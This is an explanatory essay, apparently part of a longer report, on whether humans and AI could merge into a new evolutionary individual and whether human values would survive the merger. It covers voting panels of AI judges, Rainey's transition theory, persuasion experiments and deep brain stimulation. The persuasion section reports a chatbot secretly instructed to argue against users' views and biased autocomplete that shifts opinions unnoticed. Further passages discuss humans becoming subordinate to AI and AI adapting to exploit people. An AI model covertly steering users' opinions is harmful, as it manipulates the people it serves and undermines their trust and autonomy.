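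Their better argument for a mixture is that no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. They want government AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI could look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, and a court's AI could review the risk scores that an executive agency's AI produces. Without such systems, they think, business graduates with spreadsheets would have to catch trading systems that collude with one another. The tribunal could likewise use its own AI to review the benefits office's decisions.

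### Three judges

Several unreliable judgments can be combined into a more reliable one. The mathematician John von Neumann used this idea when he wanted to build a successor to ENIAC, an early electronic computer. As Sandberg told the story to the Future of Life Institute, people warned von Neumann that the valves in a larger machine would fail so often that it would always be broken. He showed that replacing each component with three copies and taking a majority vote would produce fewer failures than using one component alone.

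The same arithmetic applies to judges. Suppose three judges each get 10% of cases wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Grouping nine judges into three such panels and taking a majority vote of the panels cuts the error rate to about 0.23%. Repeating the grouping with 27 judges brings it below 0.002%.

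Majority voting reduces errors only if each judge is wrong less than half the time, assuming the votes are counted perfectly. If each judge is wrong 60% of the time, a panel of three is wrong 65% of the time, and more judges make it worse. If the counting can also go wrong, repeated voting stops helping once the count fails more than one time in six.

Sandberg suspects that AI has a threshold of this kind. Below a certain error rate, developers could combine unreliable systems into a very reliable one, at first through simple repetition and later through more efficient methods. This would make a large difference on long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step task will be free of errors only 37% of the time. Cutting the chance of error to 0.1% per step raises that to 90%. In 2025 he said that nobody knew where the threshold was, but that AI might cross it within a few years.

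However, copies of one AI model are not independent judges. They may all misread the same unusual medical certificate. Each judge in the table is assumed to be wrong in 10% of cases overall. In the right-hand column, that includes 2% of cases that every judge gets wrong because of a shared flaw.

| Judges voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 2% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
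| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Adding more copies cannot bring the error rate in the right-hand column below 2%. In an office with 10,000 claims a month, that means at least 200 wrong decisions a month, concentrated on the same kind of claimant. Every copy would agree on these decisions, so a unanimous vote would make the worst mistakes look the most certain. If the tribunal used the same model, it would reject the appeals as well.

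People who read 150 randomly chosen claims from scratch would have about a 95% chance of coming across at least one of these mistakes, though they would still have to recognise it. At the old pace of eight claims a day, reading them would take one officer about 19 working days.

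## Human-AI combinations as a new kind of evolving individual

Living things that used to reproduce separately have sometimes evolved into parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. Biologists call this a transition in individuality. It combines the parts much more tightly than an office combines people and AI when it adopts AI one task at a time, since the staff can resign and live without the office. Since 2023, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has argued that people and AI could go through such a transition.

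### What counts as an evolving individual

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and the differences must cause some members to leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). The conditions don't require genes, so they could apply to things that aren't alive.

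The conditions for natural selection can hold at several levels at once. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) gives the example of honeybees. Colonies differ from one another and produce new colonies, which resemble the old ones because their members descend from a single queen. Individual bees and the cells inside them also meet the conditions. What helps one level can harm another, as when a cancerous cell multiplies at the body's expense.

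Rainey thinks human societies fail the test because they don't have offspring. One society may expand and displace another, as grey squirrels displaced red squirrels in parts of Britain, but that isn't reproduction. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* reports an opposing proposal by Andersson and Czárán that closed human groups, each with its own culture, became higher-level units more than half a million years ago. In Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas also counts the first human societies as a major transition. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since some biologists call any great change in how living things store and pass on information a major transition, while Rainey is interested only in changes that also create a new unit of selection.

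### Relatives and unlike partners

Some transitions unite relatives, and biologists call these fraternal transitions. Animal bodies began this way, when cells stayed together after dividing. The cells were nearly identical genetically, so a cell that stopped reproducing still passed on its genes through the others. The difficulty was getting the group to reproduce as a unit.

An egalitarian transition unites unlike partners that have different genes and can each reproduce alone, so the difficulty is getting them to reproduce together. The standard example is the complex cell that makes up animals, plants and fungi. It began when two very different microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, combined. Rainey leaves open whether one engulfed the other or the other invaded, but once one lived inside the other, they survived or died together.

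People and AI would be partners of different kinds, but Rainey also considers how people alone might form a fraternal unit, one made of similar members. A government could assign everyone to a group, forbid them to move or to have children outside it, and replace each unsuccessful group with half of a successful one. He thinks this would last only as long as the government enforced it, since individuals would gain by breaking the rules. The arrangement could sustain itself if one woman in each group had all the children, like a queen bee, but he considers that extremely unlikely and says it would be "truly horrific" to people living now.

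### Selection imposed from outside

It is hard to explain how any transition starts, because natural selection can't shape how a group reproduces until groups reproduce. Rainey's answer is "ecological scaffolding", in which the environment at first supplies what the group lacks.

He imagines a pond where bacteria need to be near the surface to get enough oxygen. Single cells settle on reeds and grow into mats at the surface, one anchored to each reed. A mat eventually gets too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new one. Because the reeds are spaced apart, the mats differ, leave offspring and pass on their characteristics, even though the bacteria have evolved no means of doing any of this.

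Rainey also describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put an even mixture, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. In a comparison group they chose the 30 wells at random. Green bacteria grew faster, and after 35 rounds they had taken over every well in the comparison group. Both strains survived where the researchers had selected for yellow.

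The experiment shows that selecting whole communities can keep two partners together when one would otherwise crowd out the other. It doesn't show that they would stay together after the researchers stopped selecting. For that, Rainey relies on mathematical models in which the partners evolve ways to correct the mixture themselves and continue to do so without outside selection.

### The child who inherits an AI

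Rainey thinks a law could do for people and AI what the wells did for the bacteria. It would require everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy what their devices had learned onto the ones they gave their children. Nobody would need to put AI into human genes. Something similar already happens when a parent hands down a phone with its apps and settings.

To see why the copying matters, suppose half of all mothers use an AI assistant that makes family life easier, and have 2.2 children on average. The other half use one that fills their evenings with work, and have 1.8. If each child gets a copy of its mother's assistant, the family-friendly kind will rise from 50% of the population to 88% in ten generations, or about 300 years. If children instead get whatever assistant is on sale when they turn ten, the advantage won't build up from one generation to the next.

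Rainey suspects that copying from one parent would work best, because offspring usually inherit mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, from one parent. If both parents contributed mitochondria, the two sets could conflict and harmful mutations could spread.

At first the AI would depend entirely on people, who could manage without it. But selection would favour people and assistants that did well together, even if they did badly apart. Rainey expects the dependence to become mutual and eventually make the law unnecessary.

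He considers the objection that the same applies to hammers, which have also changed along with their users. He answers that a hammer hardly responds to its owner, whereas an AI can learn from a person and prompt them to act at once. In 2023 he called such transitions "imminently realizable". He worried most that a state or religious group could interfere with the copying so that every child's assistant served its goals.

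### Three routes

Rainey developed the idea with another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, in a 2025 opinion article in PNAS. The article's opening, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a single AI system spread across the world. The system does not reproduce, but it advises people, mediates between them, learns from them and probably modifies its own code. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in such a future could supply reproduction and energy while the AI served as the centre for information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people marry, what careers they have and which schools they get into.

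A single system that never reproduces doesn't fit Lewontin's conditions well, because it has no offspring to inherit anything. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing three routes that human-AI evolution might take.

Lasting AI stays in place across human generations. Its developers retrain and update it, so it keeps its improvements without having descendants. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description.

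AI that copies itself forms its own lineages, with variations that later copies inherit. These lineages might enter partnerships with people, as microbes do with animals. Their interests could diverge from people's, so the partnerships would need a way to punish or avoid bad partners.

Inherited AI passes from parents to children, as in Rainey's example from 2023.

For a new individual to exist, the combination of human and AI must meet Lewontin's conditions. It isn't enough for the human to meet them alone:

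| Route | Do combinations vary? | Do new combinations resemble their parents? | Do some combinations leave more offspring? | New individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI | Somewhat, as people use it differently | No, only the people have parents | No, only the people reproduce | No |
| Self-copying AI | Yes | Yes, if both partners' offspring stay together | Yes, if the partnership affects reproduction | Possible |
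| Inherited AI | Yes | Yes, through copying | Yes, if the AI affects how many children people have | Possible, and the clearest case |

AI that persists over many generations resembles a climate. Animals in a cold climate evolve thicker fur, but an animal and a climate don't have offspring together. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Their reproduction would then depend on the AI, but the human-AI combination would still have no line of descent.

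Self-copying and inherited AI could lead to the same result from different starting points. A self-copying AI starts as a separate partner and becomes part of human reproduction, while an inherited AI starts as something people made. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" if the new part comes from within the lineage it later joins. He thinks people could easily miss such a transition because they would keep seeing the new part as a tool.

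Rainey's best biological evidence that one lineage can produce another comes from contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. The cancer cells descend from the tissues of an animal that died long ago, and they now spread from host to host and evolve as separate lineages. This evidence is less favorable to human-AI combination, because a self-copying AI might likewise break away from the people who made it instead of joining them. Rainey replies that a breakaway lineage can sometimes be brought back in. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a group came to found new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies.

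Rainey is more cautious in 2026 than in 2023. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that he is working out how a transition could be recognised, not predicting one.

### Firms that copy themselves

Firms already vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring a way of working. AI agents could lower that cost by storing what the firm knows and how it does things. To create a new firm, the owners could copy the agents, hire new people and let the agents train them.

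A hypothetical insurance brokerage in Lyon has an AI that has learned to price policies, settle complaints and train staff. The owners copy the AI to Turin and hire twelve people there. The Turin firm discovers that it keeps more customers if someone phones them before their policies expire, and its AI starts scheduling the calls. The Turin firm does so well that it pays for two more, which inherit the practice, while the Lyon firm founds no others. The firms vary, new ones resemble the firms they came from, and the phone calls spread because they help a firm make copies of itself.

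Suppose an experienced broker in Turin often overrules the AI's prices, and is usually right. The new firms benefit from her judgment only if the AI has learned it. Otherwise they will do worse than Turin, because its owners can't copy her. The firms that copy themselves most reliably would be those that depend least on anyone's personal judgment. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

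This example fits Lewontin's conditions, but the people probably wouldn't be part of the new individual. Only the AI has offspring. The staff in Turin aren't descended from the staff in Lyon, because each firm recruits its own people, as a bird collects new twigs for each nest. In the complex cell, the descendants of both partners stayed together. Schönfeldt, who calls the results preliminary, argues that members of a successful firm would gain an evolutionary advantage. In biology that would mean having more surviving descendants, which working for a successful firm doesn't guarantee.

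### Evolving together and thinking together

In reply to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human-AI combination could evolve as one unit without thinking as one. A woman who inherited her mother's assistant might consult it as she would consult a lawyer, yet the two could still be a unit of selection. Conversely, a person and their exocortex could be a single thinker, but if nobody inherited the exocortex, the combination would have no descendants.

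Shi distinguishes five levels of integration. At the lowest, people could give up the AI without changing how they usually think. At the next, which Shi considers common today, AI finds or organises information while people control the goals and judgements. The middle levels involve lasting routines and shared records. At the highest, a person and an AI would together maintain and revise memories of events and use them for many purposes, guided by the person's goals and values. Shi finds no evidence that anyone has reached this level.

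Researchers could test whether a user and an AI form a single individual by checking whether each changes the other. For example, they could check whether a user's memory that a meeting went badly changes the AI's record of it. If the AI then brings up a forgotten remark, they could check whether this changes how the user later remembers the meeting and plans the next one. These changes would have to last and carry over to other tasks. Depending on an AI wouldn't be enough, just as drivers can be lost without satellite navigation and still decide for themselves where to go.

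### Nucleus and mitochondrion

In every known transition, the parts have lost autonomy. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently, and most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants after the animal dies. When an archaeon and a bacterium combined to form the complex cell, the bacterium lost far more autonomy. It became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, which arose from the archaeon and regulates the cell.

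Rainey warns that humans could become like mitochondria, a subordinate part of a larger individual. The part that best coordinates information, development and reproduction may end up in control, and it might not be the biological one. He adds that having created AI "would confer no protection", because selection on a combination depends on how well it reproduces, not where its parts came from.

The complex cell only partly supports this warning. It shows that partners can end up very unequal, but not that the one that starts a partnership is likely to lose control of it. The archaeon may well have been the host, in which case the host kept control.

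Hochberg is less worried. He told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the whole gained that stability, and a mitochondrion, unlike a person, can't mind losing its autonomy. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and Rainey want people to steer towards cooperation with AI while keeping human agency. If transitions always reduce the parts' autonomy, people would have to stop partway or be the first parts to keep their agency through a full transition.

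### Agüera y Arcas on symbiosis

In *What Is Intelligence?*, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas discuss a much more hopeful view of the same history. The conversation accompanies Agüera y Arcas's 2025 book of the same name. He thinks life normally becomes more complex through mergers. Termites, for example, can live on wood because organisms in their guts digest it. Biologists list only the largest mergers as major transitions, but he sees smaller ones everywhere and expects the union of human and machine intelligence to be the next large one.

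He disagrees with people who expect machines to replace humanity. Bacteria survived the evolution of complex cells and gained new places to live, and the guts of animals later became homes for single-celled life. He calls the fear of replacement "dominance-hierarchy thinking", which treats relations between species as if they were fights between monkeys over mates. He admits that history also includes die-offs, collapses and "aggressive symbioses".

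Agüera y Arcas (2025) argues in *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness* that people and technology are parts of one living system because they already depend on each other. Building advanced machines takes both people and other machines, and today's city populations couldn't survive without tractors, trucks and irrigation pumps. For these reasons, he thinks the astronomer Robert Jastrow was not quite right when he called people the reproductive organs of the computer in 1981.

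He is right that a new form of life doesn't have to wipe out the old ones. But most of the bacteria that flourished after the complex cell appeared had never joined it, so their success is better evidence that people could thrive outside a merger than within one. A group can also survive in far smaller numbers, as horses did after the tractor arrived, and its survival is little evidence of how its members live.

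One of Reboil's own experiments shows replacement as well as growth. His *What is Intelligence?* (2025), a transcript of a talk, describes a computer "soup" of 8,192 short strings of random symbols, a few of which were program instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program and separated them again. After several million rounds, programs that copied themselves had appeared, which is evidence that self-copying can arise without a designer. These programs overwrote strings that couldn't copy themselves, and at one point a single program accounted for about 5,000 of the strings.

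### Design and updates

AI companies design their products deliberately, but design and natural selection can work together. Dog breeders choose which dogs to mate, and the researchers who studied the red and green bacteria chose which wells to keep. Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be accidental. Rainey concedes only that design makes it harder to say what counts as reproduction for an AI.

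Central updates are a bigger obstacle. In the example of the mothers' assistants, the family-friendly kind reached 88% after 300 years. If one company then sent the same update to every device, children would still receive their mothers' assistants, but the assistants could all become alike overnight. Inherited AI can evolve with families only if updates preserve what each family's AI has learned, and most people today use models that a company can change for everyone at once.

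A company or government could therefore prevent a transition by keeping control of the software. Rainey worried about this same control in 2023, because whoever could update every assistant could also influence every user.

### Slow human generations

A human generation takes roughly 30 years, while companies replace AI models within months. If selection had to work through human births, the family-friendly assistant would take about 23 generations, or nearly 700 years, to go from 50% to 99%, even with the strong advantage in the example. The technology is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

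Firms avoid this delay because they can hire adults. Suppose two kinds of self-copying firm start out equally common, and one doubles in number every year while the other grows by 50%. After ten years, the faster-growing kind will make up about 95% of the total. Culture can change quickly too. *Cognition spaces* (2026) points out that language models can quickly and cheaply copy and recombine words, ideas and norms, which once depended on human minds and institutions to spread.

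Slow human generations don't prevent rapid selection of human-AI combinations, but they mean that the AI would do nearly all the evolving, while people stayed genetically much the same and adapted by learning. That could be good for people if the AI adapted to serve them better, but it could also adapt to exploit weaknesses that people have no time to evolve out of. Agüera y Arcas similarly argues that intelligence in general makes manipulation and parasitism possible, as well as cooperation.

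People could also become dependent without any genetic change. Someone who grew up with an assistant that handled every appointment, payment and argument might never learn to manage without one.

### Replaceable mitochondria

Rainey describes the position people might end up in as "essential but subordinate", but "essential" may be too optimistic. Mitochondria survived because cells needed the energy they supplied. People could count on the same protection only while an AI needed them for something, and power stations can already supply its energy.

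Agüera y Arcas gives a reason to doubt that any part is safe from replacement because of its function. Human cells can make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy, with or without oxygen, and the rest of the body can use it either way. He concludes that a living system needs the function performed, whichever part performs it.

Even mitochondria turned out to be dispensable in at least one case. In 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had no mitochondria at all. Its ancestors had them, but it now gets energy without oxygen and appears to have acquired bacterial genes for another essential job that mitochondria usually do.

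## Whether human values survive being joined to a machine

A mitochondrion has no values for the cell to preserve. People do, and most of those who favour integration hope that a combined system would share them. Their argument has four premises:

1. The combined system contains human beings.
2. Human beings bring human values with them.
3. Those values steer the whole system.
4. Joining the system doesn't change those values.

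If all four premises are true, the whole system keeps human values. Few people would dispute that a combined system contains people or that people have values, but even these two premises imply less than they seem to.

### Whose values get in

A human-machine system might include only some people. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) asks who would get to merge with a superintelligence, and predicts that technology billionaires would keep the rest of humanity out. That is a guess about their motives, but a system joined to only a few people would at best have those people's values, and they might care little about anyone else. In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics*, the British engineer Kevin Warwick (2003) warned that cyborgs, people who are part machine, could act against the interests of humanity. In *Transhumanism*, Warwick (2016) asked whether they would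 see ordinary humans much as humans now see cows or chimpanzees.

People don't bring all their values to every task. A system that uses someone's brain to recognise faces gets that person's skill with faces, but may not use their sense of fairness. The values that do enter the system may include spite and loyalty to one's own side as well as kindness.

Still, including a person in the system has one advantage over writing human values into a machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that moral philosophers have found no satisfactory formal statement of human values, and that people are often unaware of their own. A person inside the system could object to a plan without having to state their values, provided that the system showed them the plan and that their objection counted.

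### Musk's third layer

Musk has a theory of why the objection would count. When Lex Fridman asked him in 2024 what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, he suggested that they might be a "source of will" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). The limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and basic drives, produces desires for things such as food and sex. The cortex is much smarter, yet it puts a great deal of effort into satisfying them. Phones and computers already form a third layer that helps with this, and Musk thought that AI, if all went well, might be trying to make the human limbic system happy too. In an earlier interview quoted by Inverse, he described a digital layer "vastly more intelligent than the cortex" that would coexist peacefully with the other two.

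The comparison shows that something smart can serve something less smart, but the cortex is bound to the limbic system in ways an AI might not be bound to its user. The two share a body, so a cortex that let the body starve would starve too. Hunger and pain reach the cortex involuntarily, and no outside company can give it new goals overnight. An AI layer would get its goals from its training, could keep running after its user died, and might also serve the firm that sold it.

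Musk's account of the brain is also out of date. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned the idea of a newer layer added to an unchanged reptile brain, because the cortex and the limbic structures developed together and constantly influence each other. Even in his version, the older layer doesn't always control behavior, since people can go on hunger strike.

People have also learned to satisfy their drives without achieving what those drives evolved for. Artificial sweeteners supply the taste of sugar without the energy, and Musk remarked that most sex has no purpose beyond pleasure. A third layer could likewise serve the limbic system by supplying pleasure directly. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a machine built to satisfy human preferences might alter people's brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to provide. That outcome would fulfill Musk's hope that everyone's limbic system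 would be happy.

Fridman objected that people also want other things, such as to relieve suffering. Musk answered that not everybody does. He also mentioned more intellectual goals, such as understanding the universe, and hoped that AI would share them. But if an AI might not share them, the human layer doesn't control it.

### A vote with little weight

A person can be part of a decision and hardly affect it. For example, a town might use a combined human and machine system to choose between a park and a car park. The person and the machine each score both plans out of ten, and the system adds up the weighted scores. The person gives the park 10 and the car park 0. The machine gives the park 4 and the car park 6.

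| Weight on the person's scores | Park | Car park | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 6.0 | Car park |
| 10% | 4.6 | 5.4 | Car park |
| 20% | 5.2 | 4.8 | Park |
| 50% | 7.0 | 3.0 | Park |

With a weight of 10%, the person can't save the park even by preferring it as strongly as the scale allows. In general, a person with weight *h* can overturn the machine's choice only if the machine's scores for the two plans differ by less than

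10*h* / (1 − *h*) points.

At 10% that is about 1.1 points, and at 1% it is 0.1 points. Human values would then settle only the choices about which the machine was almost indifferent.

A person can control a system's decision without having any weight in it. Someone with a veto could stop the car park, and someone who had written the machine's scoring rules could get the park while asleep, as the tenant in the earlier example got the right rent. On the other hand, a weight of 50% gives a person little control if the machine draws up the list of plans and leaves the park off it. To find out whether human values guide a system, someone has to check who sets the options and who can reject them.

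### Brain-like and alien extensions

Even if the human part has real control, its values might change once it is connected. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this depends on how engineers extend the brain. An extension that shared the brain's basic architecture and joined with it gradually might leave the person roughly human-like, with their original values. A program that worked very differently might substantially change how the original brain works. They add that even smaller differences could lead people to adopt "cyborg values", an idea they take from Warwick.

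Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that the structure of a mind limits which values it can take on. For example, they cite researchers who found that therapy doesn't reform psychopaths and may make them more dangerous, because they use their improved social skills to manipulate others, though another researcher is more hopeful. If the same lessons can affect two human brains so differently, a brain joined to alien software might learn something different from a human upbringing.

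The condition is hard to meet with current technology. The exocortex that Sotala and Valpola described would be brain-like, but nobody has built one, and the most capable AI systems aren't structured like the cortex. People who wanted to keep their values might have to accept a much weaker extension than other people use.

Surgeons implanted 100 electrodes in a nerve in Warwick's arm, and he used them to control a robotic hand across the Atlantic and to feel signals from its fingertips. He also exchanged simple signals with his wife's nervous system. He argues that a person wearing glasses is still an autonomous human, even if the glasses contain a computer, but that a person whose brain is part machine is different, because the place where they make moral decisions is no longer purely human. If that brain is also on a network, he thinks the person may have to ask whether it is acceptable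 to become a mere node.

Warwick's implant was in his arm and gave him new senses and new ways to act, so it is no evidence about values. Levy, in *Cyborgs-R-Us*, replies to such fears that people are already cyborgs in a clear sense, since their great mental abilities depend as much on the world they have altered as on their brains. Warwick accepts that existing technology may have changed morals to some extent, but thinks they have mostly stayed the same. Both are guessing about how much a connection changes what people think. Researchers have begun to measure this in the loosest kind of connection, through a screen.

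### How far AI shifts opinions

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it in daily life. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants spent eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the subject.

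The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), compared with 0.36 (0.49 points) for the one open conversation. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1% of the votes and the open conversation 21%.

The hidden version had little effect mainly because basic income rarely came up. Participants who used it held more than 92,000 chat sessions, but 40% of these participants never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site to encourage it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy. This is more reassuring about chatbots than about integration, because a machine that took part in all of someone's thinking could influence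 their views without the subject first coming up in conversation.

An AI writing aid is a little closer to that. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, while an AI that favoured one side offered to complete their sentences. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, users' opinions moved towards the AI's. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggestions.

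The half-point shift is about as large as the one after open conversation in the other study, though the topics and questions differed. The important difference is that users of the writing aid didn't notice the shift. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, telling them about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its influence.

Other experiments suggest that such effects can last and extend to behaviour. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults who argued with a chatbot still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate change a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured what people did as well as what they said, and found sizable effects on political behaviour.

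Even simple perception can shift. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on the whole more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had biased. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

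Someone can change their opinion about basic income without changing their deep values. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that people resist stronger attempts to change them. Most members of cults eventually leave, and even dictators have met widespread resistance when they tried to remake their subjects. But cult leaders and dictators have had to influence people through their senses rather than by acting directly on their brains.

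### Deep brain stimulation

Some patients already live for years with a device that acts directly on the brain. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and steady electrical pulses relieve the stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. Researchers have argued for two decades about whether the treatment also changes patients' personalities.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 patients, and a close relative of each, how the patient had changed since treatment began. Twelve patients thought they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives saw more anxiety and emotional instability. Eight patients thought their agreeableness, which covers trust and consideration for others, had increased, while seven relatives thought it had decreased (the paper's abstract says four).

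Patients might well be the last to notice that they had become harder to live with. But they and their relatives were recalling changes over, typically, four years, and the disease itself can change mood and personality, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams* stresses. The study also included 15 patients who received their drug through a pump and had no electrodes. Ten of them reported becoming less organised and self-disciplined, and 11 of their relatives noticed more emotional instability, so the electrodes may not be the cause.

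In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked patients before surgery which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. The patients and their care partners rated those characteristics before the operation and again six and twelve months after it, so the comparison didn't rely on memory. In the 49 pairs who finished, the average ratings rose. Of 43 individual changes large enough to count, 38 were increases, and only four patients reported a loss. Their partners' ratings showed almost the same pattern.

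This is better evidence, and it suggests that most patients keep what they value in themselves. It would miss some changes, such as a new taste for gambling, which wouldn't appear on a list of treasured qualities. Earlier studies conflict. *Corrigendum* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2023) corrects a review by the same team with a table in which some results show a decrease in novelty-seeking, some show an increase and several show no change. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders; Technical and Ethical Considerations* cites a critical review which found that writers on ethics had given personality change far more attention than its frequency justified.

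Years of direct brain stimulation usually leave a person's character recognisable. But the devices send simple pulses to a few small targets and are designed to restore movement. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, doctors use the same technique to change what patients think and do. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a change of personality may be part of recovery from the disorder, because patients freed from their compulsions can act more as they want to.

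### When the device changes the judge

A device that writes to the brain can change what its user thinks of the device, while one that only reads from the brain leaves its user free to judge it. Noland Arbaugh's implant only reads, so he can see when it sends the cursor to the wrong square.

*The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes a hypothetical patient who agrees to stimulation for anorexia. While the current is on, she welcomes her new desires and asks for more treatment. When it is off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. The current may cause her approval, but the illness may cause her horror, so it isn't obvious which response the doctors should follow.

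A person's approval of a change is evidence that the change was good only if they would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. If half the changes a device might make are good for its user, and people with sound judgment approve of 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, their approval raises the chance that a change was good from 50% to 82%. But if the device makes 95% of users approve of whatever it has done to them, the chance stays at 50%, however many users approve.

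An off switch helps people keep their own values when they are joined to a machine. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a patient with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. With it off, he was of sound mind but bedridden. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Surgery that destroys brain tissue gives a patient only one chance to decide, but stimulation can be stopped. Pugh (2019) argues in *No going back?* that being able to stop it supports the patient's autonomy, because the patient can keep making decisions about the treatment as it goes on.

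Pugh accepts that some effects may persist after stimulation ends. Patients who had received it for more than four and a half years sometimes kept the benefit, perhaps because their brains had reorganised. An exocortex would depend on such reorganisation, so switching it off after years of use would resemble a brain injury. The person who remained wouldn't be the one who had agreed to the exocortex.

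Brain stimulation that changes a person's judgment may improve it. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* points out that stimulation might free someone from pain or help them control a compulsion, and so let them think more clearly about what they want. Outsiders need some way to tell this from manipulation, and they can't rely on the user's word alone, because the stimulation may have altered the judgment behind it. The disagreement between Parkinson's patients and their relatives suggests that relatives could provide some evidence, though they have interests too.

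Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, proposes keeping part of the judgment out of the device's control. He separates routine operations, the choice of means, and moral decisions, and argues that a device can take over the first two without threatening its user's moral autonomy. That seems right for a stimulator that adjusts its own pulses, but less convincing for a system that plans someone's whole day, because the choice of means determines which moral questions ever come up, as when the machine left the park off the list.

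### Laws on mental privacy

Lawmakers have paid more attention to devices that read from the brain than to those that write to it. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Two years later its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data that a former senator's headset had collected. Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws in 2024.

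In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to insist on explicit consent. It advises against using the technology on children except for medical treatment, and warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity. It also asks for better regulation of products that could influence behaviour or encourage addiction, which comes closer to the problem of altered values. The Recommendation does not bind the states that adopted it. Richter complains that an earlier recommendation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, mentions autonomy several times but only in a general and abstract way.

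Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble lists machine-brain interfaces as something that could make such techniques easier to use. A prosecutor would still have to prove harm, which is difficult when the person affected is happy with the result.

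Consent has the same weakness in all these laws. It protects people well when they first accept a device, but less well when the contract comes up for renewal, because by then the company's product has been adjusting the brain they decide with for a year.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

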